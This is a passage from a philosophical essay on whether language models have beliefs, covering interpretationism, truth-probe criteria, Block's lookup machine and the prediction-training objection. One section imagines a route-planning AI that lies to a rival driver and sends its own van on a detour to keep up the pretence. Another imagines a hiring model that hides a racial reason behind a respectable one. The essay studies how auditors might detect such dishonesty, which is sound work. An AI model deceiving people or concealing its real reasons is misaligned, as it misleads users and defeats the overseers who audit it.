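He predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk because "believes\*" is awkward to say. In his example, someone moves a patient's pills while a robot nursing assistant is away. The robot goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were there. After a while, he expects, this use of "believes" will seem literal, and philosophers who still ask whether the robot *really* believes anything will seem to be quibbling. This is a prediction about language. If "belief" changes its meaning, people could be right to say that robots believe things,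 but whether robots have experiences would still be an open question.

### Informing or misleading?

These accounts all face the problem raised by the chess program, whose moves fitted both a desire to win and a desire to lose. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that many philosophers who define belief by dispositions think we cannot describe what a belief disposes someone to do without mentioning desires, or what a desire disposes them to do without mentioning beliefs.

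Suppose the route planner tells a driver from a rival company, "The bridge is closed." It may believe this and want to inform him, or it may believe the bridge is open and want to mislead him. Both interpretations explain what it said.

We can sometimes tell whether the planner was informing the driver or misleading him by having it route one of its own vans, so that it has a stake in the route. It will use the detour if it was informing him, but if it was misleading him, it will send the van across the open bridge, since it has no obvious reason to avoid it.

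A careful planner that is lying about the bridge being closed might realise that the rival could see the van crossing it, and send the van on the detour to keep up the pretence. A tester can then make the detour longer. If the pretence is worth an hour of the van's time to the planner, it will accept a detour of 20 minutes but not one of 90. An honest planner that is sure the bridge is closed will accept either, since the van can't cross a closed bridge.

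But some pairs of interpretations survive any change in the stakes. Imagine that the tester offers the planner bets in minutes of delivery time. It gains *g* minutes if the bridge is closed and loses *l* minutes if the bridge is open. Suppose first that the planner has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is closed, and values every minute equally. It should accept a bet when

0.9 × *g* > 0.1 × *l*

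which means whenever *l* is less than 9 times *g*. Now suppose instead that its credence is only 0.1, but that it cares 81 times as much about each minute if the bridge is closed as it does if the bridge is open. It should accept when

0.1 × 81 × *g* > 0.9 × *l*

which again means whenever *l* is less than 9 times *g*. So the planner would accept exactly the same bets whether it thought the bridge was almost certainly closed or almost certainly open. The tester could offer a thousand more of these bets and learn nothing about which it was.

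This is an old problem in decision theory. Wilder mentions Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if maximising expected utility according to some set of probabilities. To get a *unique* set, Savage had to assume that how much someone values an outcome does not depend on which state the world is in. The planner that gives some minutes 81 times as much weight violates that assumption.

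An interpretationist can reply that this second interpretation is absurd. The planner has read the notice, so it ought to believe that the bridge is closed, and nothing about its purpose explains why minutes would matter so much more when a bridge is shut. Wilder argues that we can fit any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences, so we need a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. Davidson's principle of charity and the first steps of Dennett's recipe provide one.

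The deceiver is harder to dismiss in this way. Deceiving a rival is an intelligible aim, and a planner trained to win business might well acquire it. Charity would also be a poor default for an auditor checking a model for dishonesty, since it favours the honest interpretation until there is evidence against it. She has to find situations, like the long detour, in which the two interpretations predict different behaviour.

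*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that this kind of underdetermination threatens Chalmers's plan for thought logging. It draws on W. V. O. Quine and Davidson, who held that incompatible interpretations can satisfy every constraint equally well. If that happens with an AI agent, there is no single list of beliefs and desires to record, and the log's entries will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The log also could not settle whether the agent is trustworthy, since that seems to depend on what it believes and wants. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or defend stricter constraints that leave only one interpretation.

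How much this matters depends on what the interpretations disagree about. If they predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, a company can rely on the planner equally well under either. The danger is that two interpretations fit every test so far but predict different behaviour in a situation nobody has tried. More tests can help with that, and so can evidence from inside the model. But if a log is meant to record what the planner *really* believes, the abstract's challenge remains unanswered until someone defends a constraint that rules out the alternatives.

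### Do thermostats believe things?

Chalmers credits a thermostat only with generalized attitudes. Dennett was willing to say that it has very simple beliefs and differs from us in degree. Many people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the theory.

DeVita applies the complaint to AI. From the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the apartment. These descriptions fit the behaviour, but DeVita thinks they can be false. Deep Blue may just be processing data about positions, without doing anything that resembles pondering a move. He argues that words like "believe" and "want" imply psychological and neural states like those of living things, so using them for language models causes confusion.

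Goldstein and Lederman's condition lets them exclude the thermostat. We can predict its behaviour from the fact that a switch closes below a certain temperature, and adding that it believes the room is cold doesn't help us predict anything more. The route planner's belief about the bridge, by contrast, helps us predict many kinds of behaviour, and no comparably simple description of its mechanism would do the same. Deep Blue is harder to exclude, because its opponents could in practice predict its moves only by considering what a good player would do. An interpretationist might accept that it had beliefs, but only about chess.

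The fact that Deep Blue processes data also does not show that it lacks beliefs. Maria thinks about dinner even though her neurons are exchanging chemicals. DeVita's argument also needs the claim that belief requires something like a brain, and Chalmers's Martian example was meant to cast doubt on that claim. Schwitzgebel makes the same point with an alien that recoils in horror from plaid dungarees. But his alien has the feelings as well as the behaviour, so the example does not show that behaviour alone would be enough for belief.

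DeVita also warns against trusting our instincts. People evolved to read the minds of other people, and a fluent chatbot can trigger that ability whether or not it has a mind, which is a good reason not to count the feeling of talking to someone as evidence. This warning does not affect an interpretationist who relies on successful predictions, although those may be harder to make than they seem. A reader of the online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* objects that we fill in many details from experience when we interpret people, and would have to learn different ones for language models. Until we do, treating a model as a rational agent will predict less than treating a person as one.

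As a replacement, DeVita proposes "cognitive graphs", which describe a system's states without psychological terms. In a K-state, the system takes a question, searches its information and returns a single true answer, such as that the sky is blue. A B-state is similar, but attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 to the answer. These definitions avoid suggesting that a model has a brain, but they seem to cover even more systems than interpretationism does. A searchable encyclopedia could be in a K-state about the sky, even though it never does anything with the information.

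### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by finding the whole conversation so far in a table and printing the reply listed there. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, so the machine talks as well as a person, but it seems to have no intelligence. Block offered it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by its conversation.

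If someone asks the machine about the bridge, it replies that the bridge is closed, and it corrects anyone who denies this. An interpretationist who looks only at its conversation would have to say that the machine believes the bridge is closed. But it gives each answer only because the programmers put that answer in the table.

Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Removing the nonsense sequences, which are most of them, would still leave far too many. This does not answer Block, who needs the machine to be possible only in principle to show that something could behave as if it had beliefs without having any.

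Some superficialists would accept the result. Schwitzgebel notes that on purely behavioural views, even something made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like someone who did. Anyone who finds that absurd could adopt his own view, on which a lookup table would be at best an in-between case because it presumably has no experiences. But then we could no longer settle whether a language model believes something by watching what it does.

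Language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model can still answer a particular question correctly only because it has seen the question before or picked up on a superficial cue. A model that has memorised "The bridge is closed" from many similar notices might repeat it without being able to plan a route around the closure.

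Behavioural tests work better here than Block's example suggests. His machine passes every test because its table is complete, whereas a model that relies on memorised answers has gaps. Testers can look for these gaps by rewording a question or asking one that the training data is unlikely to contain, such as whether a van that left the depot at 8:10 and has already turned towards the bridge can still make a nine o'clock delivery. If the model keeps answering such new questions sensibly, memorisation becomes a less likely explanation.

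Even so, anyone who thinks Block's machine lacks beliefs must think that what happens inside a system matters to whether it has beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate the disagreement with a model that refers back to something personal a user told it earlier in the conversation. Suppose the user mentions a nut allergy and the model later leaves satay off a menu. An interpretationist might say that the model formed a belief about the allergy and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for an internal state that represents the allergy and helps to produce the menu. Block's machine would print the same menu without any such state.

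## The view that belief is an internal representation, and four criteria for it

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that causes behaviour. They treat leaving satay off the menu as evidence of a belief about the nut allergy, much as a doctor treats a fever as evidence of an infection.

Block's machine is one reason to hold this view. Another is that we often explain an action by one belief or desire when others would have led to the same action. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe Alice, who wants to send some emails and also to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do either at her office, and she goes there. We assume there is a fact about which desire led her to go, although either would have been enough. Her dispositions are the same whichever desire it was, so the fact must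 be about what happened inside her.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The model might recommend against a candidate because of race but give a respectable reason instead. To check for this, an auditor could resubmit the application with a different name, but she can't vary every feature that might have made a difference. It would help to know which internal states produced the recommendation.

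Herrmann and Levinstein also think that the usual behavioural methods suit people better than models. An economist can find out what Maria believes by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Engineers can, however, both record and edit a model's activations. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could say that models did no long-term planning, but coding agents now work through long tasks, which gives an interpreter much more behaviour to go on. Being able to look inside a model is still an advantage.

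### What makes a state a representation

Suppose engineers find a pattern of activations inside the route planner that appears when the planner has read that the bridge is closed. Does the pattern represent the closure? Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) goes through the leading theories of representation and argues that language models meet the main condition of each.

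On informational theories, a state can represent only what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske's definition is strict. Under suitable background conditions, the pattern carries the information that the bridge is closed only if

P(bridge closed | pattern) = 1

Other philosophers require only that the pattern make the closure more likely. If the bridge is closed on 5% of all days but on 90% of the days when the pattern appears, the pattern meets this weaker definition but not Dretske's. The evidence comes from probes, because a probe whose only input is the activations can't recover information they don't carry. Goldstein and Levinstein cite probes that recover the tense of a sentence or the position in a game of Othello.

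A probe may also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Jerry Fodor therefore required a representation to have causal powers, which researchers can test for by editing the representation. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that representation. Goldstein and Levinstein report that such experiments have succeeded for grammatical number and for board positions in Othello.

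Fodor also required that the effects resemble ordinary reasoning. A pattern that made the planner avoid the bridge and also recommend umbrellas would be a poor candidate for representing the closure. On this point, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Musker and Pavlick. In one of its stories, Jane ties cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses the object on another spill. The object's structure and what John does with it affect whether people call it a mop more than what Jane made it for. GPT-4's judgements showed a similar pattern. Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 contains a causal model of mops, because they had seen only its answers. There are also negative results, such as models that learn "A is B" and then fail on "B is A".

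Structural theories compare a representation to a map, on which the distances between symbols match the relative distances between cities. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with examples that described where the 1 was. After examples that used only north and east, GPT-3 could also describe positions to the south and west, so it seems to relate the four directions to each other correctly. But structure alone can't determine what a state represents, since a family tree and a company's organisation chart can have the same shape.

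None of this explains how a state could be mistaken. If the pattern sometimes appears when the bridge is open, we could say that it misrepresents the bridge, or that it correctly represents something else, such as the presence of a notice. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong by its own standards, not just by an outside interpreter's.

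Teleosemantic theories use a state's function to determine whether it is correct or mistaken. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch more flies. If such a state occurs when nothing is there, it has failed at what evolution selected it for, so the toad has made a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects a model's weights in a similar way, by keeping changes that reduce its errors. Unlike genetic mutations, these changes aren't random, but both processes give a system a normal way of working from which it can depart. Critics object that training selects for predicting text, not for being right about what the text describes.

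There is some evidence for each condition, but much of it comes from different systems. The mop study used GPT-4's answers, the grid study used GPT-3's, and the Othello study used a small network trained only on that game. The Othello network comes closest to meeting several conditions at once, because researchers could read and edit its internal representation of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the conditions come in degrees and that even a Roomba may meet some of them slightly, but they think language models meet them to a much higher degree.

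### From representation to belief

The planner might represent the bridge as closed only because a user asked what would happen if it were. To believe that the bridge is closed, the planner must also be disposed to act as if it is. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions. Coding agents make plans, test their code and revise it when a test fails, which looks like acting on beliefs about the program. But a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

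Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One response is to look for a separate believer in each conversation, much as Goldstein and Lederman do. Another is to say that a model has stable beliefs but tells each user what will please them. The problem affects representationalists as well as interpretationists. A representation of the closure is hard to call a belief if it guides the planner in one conversation and does nothing in the next. Goldstein and Levinstein still expect the question to become easier for representationalists as researchers learn what a model's internal states do.

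### Harding's three requirements

Researchers who want to test a claim about representation need something more definite than a choice of theories. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from an imagined mistake by BERT, an early language model. BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To find out whether she is right, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding sets three requirements:

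- *Information*: BERT's activations carry information about which words are nouns and which are verbs.
- *Use*: BERT uses this information to judge whether sentences are grammatical.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, represent a noun as a verb.

If BERT uses the information, that helps explain why it usually judges sentences correctly, and a misrepresentation can explain why it got this one wrong. Harding proposes testing both explanations by intervening on BERT's activations. Researchers can remove the information about nouns and verbs, changing as little else as possible, and check whether BERT's judgements get worse. They can also correct its representation of "waltzes" from verb to noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the misrepresentation probably caused the error.

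Harding regards these requirements as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. They also apply to much besides belief, since BERT could represent "waltzes" as a verb without having any belief about whether John danced. Herrmann and Levinstein look more specifically for an internal *representation of truth*, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output.

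### A direction that seems to track truth

Such a mark might take the form of a direction. The activations for a token at one layer are a list of numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. A direction is another list of numbers, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. The score of a sentence measures how far its point lies in that direction:

score = *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*a*ₙ

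Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there are only two and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If "Leeds is in England" produces the activations (3, 4), its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If "Leeds is in France" produces (−2, −1), its score is −2. A researcher tries many more statements about cities and finds that the true ones nearly always score above zero and the false ones below. She suspects she has found how the model marks statements as true. Herrmann and Levinstein would tell her to check the direction for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

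### Accuracy

A representation is accurate if what researchers read from it is mostly right on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs. If the researcher converts scores into credences, she needs a way to grade them. One is the Brier score, which gives a credence of *x* a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the statement is true and *x*² if it is false. A credence of 0.9 in a true statement costs 0.01, and a credence of 0.6 costs 0.16. Someone whose real credence is *p* but who reports *x* should expect a penalty of

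*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *x* equals *p*, so the rule rewards honest reports. Herrmann and Levinstein require a scoring rule with this property.

They include accuracy because a model's true beliefs should help explain its success. If the planner reliably gets vans to Leeds, that should be partly because it is right about where Leeds is. If the direction were wrong about most cities and the vans still arrived, the planner would be using something else to route them.

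But the researcher can't demand that a probe be accurate where the model itself is wrong. The chatbot that learned from old newspapers believes that France are the world champions, so a direction that marks this claim as true reads its belief correctly. If she counted this as an error, she might reject a good probe, or replace it with one that tracks the facts instead of the chatbot's beliefs. She should therefore test accuracy on settled facts that the model has very probably learned, just as Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences about the rain and not about monetary policy.

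Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs are *reasonable* given its training, which would be fairer to a model trained on misleading texts. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. True beliefs also explain success better than merely reasonable ones.

On settled facts, however, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Suppose the city direction tracks how often a city and a country appear together in texts. It will give "Leeds is in England" a high score and "Leeds is in France" a low one, so it will pass a test of accuracy on simple statements. But it will also give "Leeds is not in England" a high score, so it will fail on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein found a similar weakness in existing truth probes, which did badly on sentences containing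 "not".

### Coherence

If the researcher reads a credence of 0.9 in "Leeds is in England", she should read 0.1 in "Leeds is not in England", because coherent credences satisfy

credence(not *p*) = 1 − credence(*p*)

Similarly, the credence in "Leeds is in England and Lyon is in France" should be no higher than the credence in either half. Rewording a sentence should not change its credence, so "Leeds is north of London" and "London is south of Leeds" should get the same one. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be rich, so the method must work on combinations of sentences as well as on simple ones.

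Without coherence, the researcher might be measuring features of sentences rather than what the model takes to be true about Leeds. If the model marked both a claim and its negation as true, she also couldn't say what it believed. She can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1.

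False claims can be coherent with each other. For example, a direction that tracks which country each city belonged to in 1900 may handle "not" and "and" perfectly and still mark "Dublin is in the United Kingdom" and "Strasbourg is in Germany" as true. If a test included enough cities like these, the direction would fail on accuracy despite being coherent. If a researcher tested only cities that are still in the same country, such as Leeds and Lyon, it would pass on both criteria, and she might mistake it for a representation of where cities are today.

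### Uniformity

A representation is uniform if researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject. Suppose the city direction also gives "Oaks are trees" a high score and "Oaks are fish" a low one, and separates true from false statements about numbers and people in the same way. The researcher can then hope to use it on questions whose answers she doesn't know, which is where she most needs it. A direction that worked only for cities would not be uniform, even if it were accurate and coherent on that subject and the model used it there.

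Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Marks and Tegmark, who found cases where the direction of truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Better methods might still find a useful kind of uniformity. For example, a model might represent the truth of simple statements at one layer and the truth of combinations of them at a later one, and a researcher who knew this could look in the right layer for each kind of statement.

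Uniformity is less convincing than the other criteria as a condition on *belief*. We don't require Maria's brain to store facts about restaurants and facts about numbers in the same way. If a model marked truths about cities in one way and truths about plants in another, and relied on both, we would have good reason to say that it had beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of them, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. If a direction works for cities but fails for plants, the researcher needs another probe for plants, but she can't conclude that the model has no beliefs about them.

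### Use

The model must also use the representation as a belief. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, researchers tell a model that it is raining and that "you" don't want to get wet, and ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model chooses the umbrella. The researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now chooses the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the representation.

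The simplest test of the city direction is to ask the model whether "Leeds is in England" is true, push the activations towards falsehood and see whether the answer changes. But the direction might only make the model more likely to output the word "true". Asking which currency a driver will need in Leeds would be more informative. If the edit makes "pounds" a less likely answer, the direction affects the model's inferences as well as how it labels a sentence.

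A direction can be accurate, coherent and uniform but still fail the use criterion. For example, a probe might detect from the activations whether statements on any subject are true, even though the model never uses that information. The direction that tracks which places appear together in texts might meet the use criterion but fail coherence, if the model relies on it for its answers, so that editing it changes them, but still gets sentences with "not" wrong.

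Use is difficult to test because the effect a belief should have depends on what the model is trying to do. Changing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word, but changing a belief has no such standard effect. An honest planner and a deceitful one may both rely on the belief that a bridge is closed, yet tell a driver opposite things. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein knew of no comprehensive test for use across different subjects and tasks.

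### A matter of degree

Suppose the researcher finds that the direction correctly classifies 97% of simple statements about cities, 88% of those containing "not" and 62% of statements about plants. Guessing would get 50%. Suppose also that editing the direction changes the model's answer about currency in 70% of trials. Herrmann and Levinstein don't set a minimum score. They hold that the better a representation meets the criteria, the more helpful it generally is to think of it as belief-like. People aren't perfectly coherent either, and Maria has beliefs even though she sometimes walks to a restaurant she has read is closed.

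The researcher learns more from these results than she would from a yes or no. She can rely on the direction for simple statements about cities, be more careful when a sentence contains "not", and look for another representation for statements about plants. But a high score on one criterion can't always make up for a low score on another. For example, the direction would not be the model's belief if editing it never changed the model's behavior, however accurate it was.

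The criteria apply to a model at a single time, so they don't cover how its beliefs should change. For example, when the planner reads that the bridge has reopened, its beliefs about the bridge should change and most of its others should stay the same. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to add a requirement for how beliefs change, partly because researchers had not yet developed good ways to compare a model's beliefs at different times.

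### Do neural networks have separate beliefs?

Ramsey and colleagues argue that some neural networks may contain nothing that corresponds to an individual belief, and that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes theirs as the most widely debated argument from neural networks to eliminativism.

We ordinarily treat beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause things, an assumption called propositional modularity. For example, we assume that Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. We make the same assumption when we explain how someone reached a conclusion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and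 the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume that he could have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

To show how a network could violate this assumption, Ramsey and colleagues trained one to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which gave a number near 1 for "true" and near 0 for "false". It also judged "Cats have legs" correctly without having been trained on it. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, so it was not simply the first network with an entry added. Because each weight helped to store many propositions, Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition had played a part in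 an answer.

But comparing two separately trained networks doesn't show what happens when someone changes one fact in a single network. Suppose engineers edit the planner's weights so that it treats one bridge as closed. It now outputs that the bridge is closed, sends vans another way and warns customers about delays, but treats every other bridge as before. The planner has gained one belief and lost its opposite, much as Henry lost only his belief about the keys. This would show that a network can have functionally separate beliefs even if each belief involves many weights that also store other facts.

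An edit would fail if the planner repeated "The bridge is closed" but still sent vans across it, because the engineers would have changed its output and not its belief. If the edit also disrupted its information about unrelated bridges, that would support Ramsey and colleagues. Some changes to related beliefs are expected. For example, if Henry comes to believe his keys are in the refrigerator, he may conclude that they are not in his jacket. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research that locates and edits single facts in language models, so engineers can try this on real systems.

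Clouseau's case needs a further test. Suppose the planner avoids the town centre and has two reasons to, the closed bridge and a street market. Engineers could disable its representation of the bridge and find that it still avoids the centre because of the market. As with Alice, this would not tell them which reason had produced the original route. To find out, they would need to trace which representation affected that route.

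Even a perfect edit of one model couldn't answer Ramsey and colleagues' further claim that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that the theory of neural networks could describe. A representationalist could reply that each network has a state with the same role, which is to make it expect fur on a dog. An interpretationist doesn't need to reply, because interpretationism doesn't require a belief to be a separate state inside the system.

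### Can looking inside discover beliefs?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are confident that language models have beliefs, but they deny that interpretability research alone can discover them. They argue that finding an internal representation with these methods is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

To show that it is not sufficient, they describe a common way of studying networks that recognise images. Researchers find the image that activates a neuron most strongly, see that it looks like a dog's snout and conclude that the neuron represents snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label. Similarly, if the neurons that fired whenever you thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina.

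This is a good objection to inferring what a state means from how it looks. It is less effective against the tests of the city direction, which examine what the direction correlates with and what happens when someone changes it. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that data from inside a model, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about what the model represents. Harding arguably offers an argument of that kind, as do Herrmann and Levinstein.

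To show that finding a representation is not necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine someone whose brain produces sentences by rough shortcuts. Other speakers have corrected her until the shortcuts nearly always give grammatical results. A brain scan would reveal only the shortcuts, but she is still following the rules of grammar, partly because of how her community has shaped her speech. Similarly, a model might reason its way to an answer even if no probe could find the steps.

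It is more plausible that a model could believe a rule without representing it internally than that it could believe a particular fact that way. If two copies of a route-planning model differ only in that one has read a notice that a bridge is closed, and only that copy avoids the bridge, then the notice must have changed its activations in a way that affected the route. The change may be encoded in too complex a way for a simple probe to find, so a failed search is weak evidence that the planner lacks the belief. But if engineers could follow the whole computation and found only a stored reply to that exact conversation, as in Ned Block's imagined machine that looks up all its replies, a representationalist would have good reason to deny that the planner believed the bridge was closed, even if everything it said had been right.

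## The objection that training for prediction rules out belief

Suppose engineers find a state inside the route planner that represents the bridge as closed and makes the planner send vans another way. Some philosophers would still deny that this state is a belief. Their reason is that developers trained the underlying model to predict text, and a state that exists to predict text may have the wrong purpose to be a belief.

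### The argument from prediction

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, state this objection in a form that grants the other side a lot. They allow that a language model may represent the world, and may even contain a detailed model of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective just because it is false.
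2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a trained network depends on what training selected that state to do.
3. Pre-training selects states only for helping the network to predict text.
4. So the standard for these states is whether they help with prediction, and not whether they are true.
5. So none of these states is a belief.

The first premise rests on a contrast between belief and imagination. If Maria falsely imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with her imagining, but if she believes it, her belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers often express this by saying that belief aims at truth.

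The argument relies mostly on its fourth step. A true picture of the world will usually help a model predict text, but a false picture might sometimes help more because it is simpler. By the standard of pre-training, there would be nothing wrong with a model that learned the false picture.

Earlier sceptics made stronger claims than Hofweber and colleagues. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) respond to two of these claims in *Still no lie detector for language models*. Bender and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without any model of the world. Shanahan (2022) wrote that a bare-bones model is "not in the business of making judgements", and that saying it knows something is like saying that Wikipedia knows Burundi is south of Rwanda. Claims like these are hard to defend if researchers find a model of the world inside a network, as they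 did with the Othello board. Such a finding does not undermine the argument of Hofweber and colleagues, because they do not deny that the model is there.

A teleosemantic version of the objection concerns what the planner's state is about. According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, as in the example of the toad and its flies. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Karen Neander's definition, on which a heart's function is roughly whatever earlier hearts did that led natural selection to keep them. When the planner reads that the bridge is closed, a pattern appears in it. Perhaps training kept this pattern because it helped the model predict words like "detour" in texts whose writers said that a bridge was closed. Its function would then be to track what writers say about bridges. If the notice were a hoax, the pattern would still have performed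 that function, so it could not be mistaken about the bridge.

Another, simpler argument is based on imitation. People often write things like "I think the bridge is closed", so a system that imitates human writing will output such sentences whether or not it believes them. We would then not need beliefs to explain what it says.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann think the sceptics are wrong to conclude that nothing inside a language model tracks the truth just because its output is a prediction about tokens. True beliefs might help the model predict. They expect many systems to track the truth as a means to some other goal, and they think experiments will largely have to settle whether language models do. They are willing to call a state a belief if it tracks the truth and guides what the system does.

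Good predictors often have to estimate things they can't observe. Someone predicting the tosses of a bent coin sees only heads and tails, but she can predict better by estimating the coin's bias. If it has landed heads 70 times in 100, she might estimate the bias at 0.7 and use that for the next toss. Levinstein and Herrmann would find it fairly surprising if language models made no use of hidden quantities like this. For example, a bridge closure could explain why drivers in a local newspaper complain about a detour, why a nearby café has lost customers and why the number 12 bus is late, so a model that represents the closure can predict many different words from one fact.

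If, as the sceptic argues, selection for one thing could never give a state the function of tracking another, then humans would have no beliefs either. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more offspring, and it favours accuracy only when accuracy helps with that. Still, an early human who knew where the water was had a better chance of surviving to have children. It seems reasonable to say that her brain had the function of keeping track of water, just as her heart had the function of pumping blood, although selection kept both because they led to more children.

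So the fourth step of the argument does not follow from the second and third. Training might keep a state because it improves predictions, and the state might improve them by tracking whether the bridge is closed. In that case the teleosemantic version fails too, since tracking closures would be the state's function.

This doesn't prove that training does produce such states. Evolution doesn't always favour accuracy. A mouse that runs from every rustle will usually run when there is no owl, but it will live longer than a mouse that waits to be sure. Selection may have given the mouse a false belief that each rustle is an owl. Or the mouse may have an accurate credence of about 0.05 that it is an owl, and run anyway because being eaten is so much worse than losing a seed. Selection for reproduction could produce either, so a biologist has to study the mouse to find out which is right.

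However, training does not penalize a base model for being wrong about a bridge if the people who wrote about the bridge were wrong in the same way, whereas an animal that is wrong about where the water is will go thirsty whatever other animals think.

### A laboratory report and a flat-earth forum

In pre-training, the standard penalty for each prediction is

loss = −ln P(the token that actually came next)

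which is small when the model gave that token a high probability. Suppose one training text is a laboratory report. A technician dissolves potassium iodide in water, adds silver nitrate and sees a yellow solid form. A model that has learned some chemistry might give "yellow" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. A model that has learned only that solids in such reports are usually white might give "yellow" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. Training will push the second model towards the chemistry.

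Now suppose the next text comes from a flat-earth forum, where a member writes, "The horizon looks level because the earth is flat." A model that gives the last word a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. A model that completes the sentence from astronomy, and gives "flat" only 0.02, has a loss of 3.91, so training penalises it for favouring the true answer.

Both texts reward the same thing, which is knowing what the writer will write. The laboratory report rewards knowing chemistry only because technicians mostly write down what they saw. On the forum, a model could do well by knowing about the writers and nothing else. Suppose it judges from the style of an unsigned post that there is an 80% chance that the writer is a flat-earther and a 20% chance that she is an astronomer who has come to argue. If flat-earthers would write "flat" at this point 90% of the time and astronomers 5% of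 the time, then

P("flat") = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

The actual shape of the earth plays no part in this calculation.

It does matter elsewhere on the same forum. Suppose a member describes her flight from Sydney to Santiago. The usual flat-earth map, which has the North Pole at its centre, puts the two cities about 25,000 kilometres apart, a distance that would take an airliner more than a day. The real distance is less than half of that, and the flight takes about 12 hours. Knowing the real distance helps a model predict how long she says the flight took. It also helps to know what flat-earthers say about maps, because the model has to predict how she explains the short flight.

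A model could make both predictions by representing the earth as round and the forum's members as people who deny it. Another model could make them by learning the flight times that travellers report and the phrases that flat-earthers use, without connecting either to the shape of the earth. The two models might have the same loss on these posts, so the training objective alone doesn't determine which one developers get. That also depends on the size of the network, the variety of the texts and the details of the training algorithm, and the only way to find out is to study the trained model.

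Hofweber and colleagues raise a related worry about coherence. Pre-training texts contradict each other, so it seems that a model that captures them faithfully need not be consistent. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But texts that contradict each other can still be about the same world. A historian of science can predict what Ptolemy and Copernicus each wrote about the sun without contradicting herself, because she keeps track of who said what. A language model could in principle do the same, and if it did, its contradictory outputs would not show that it had contradictory beliefs.

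### What post-training rewards

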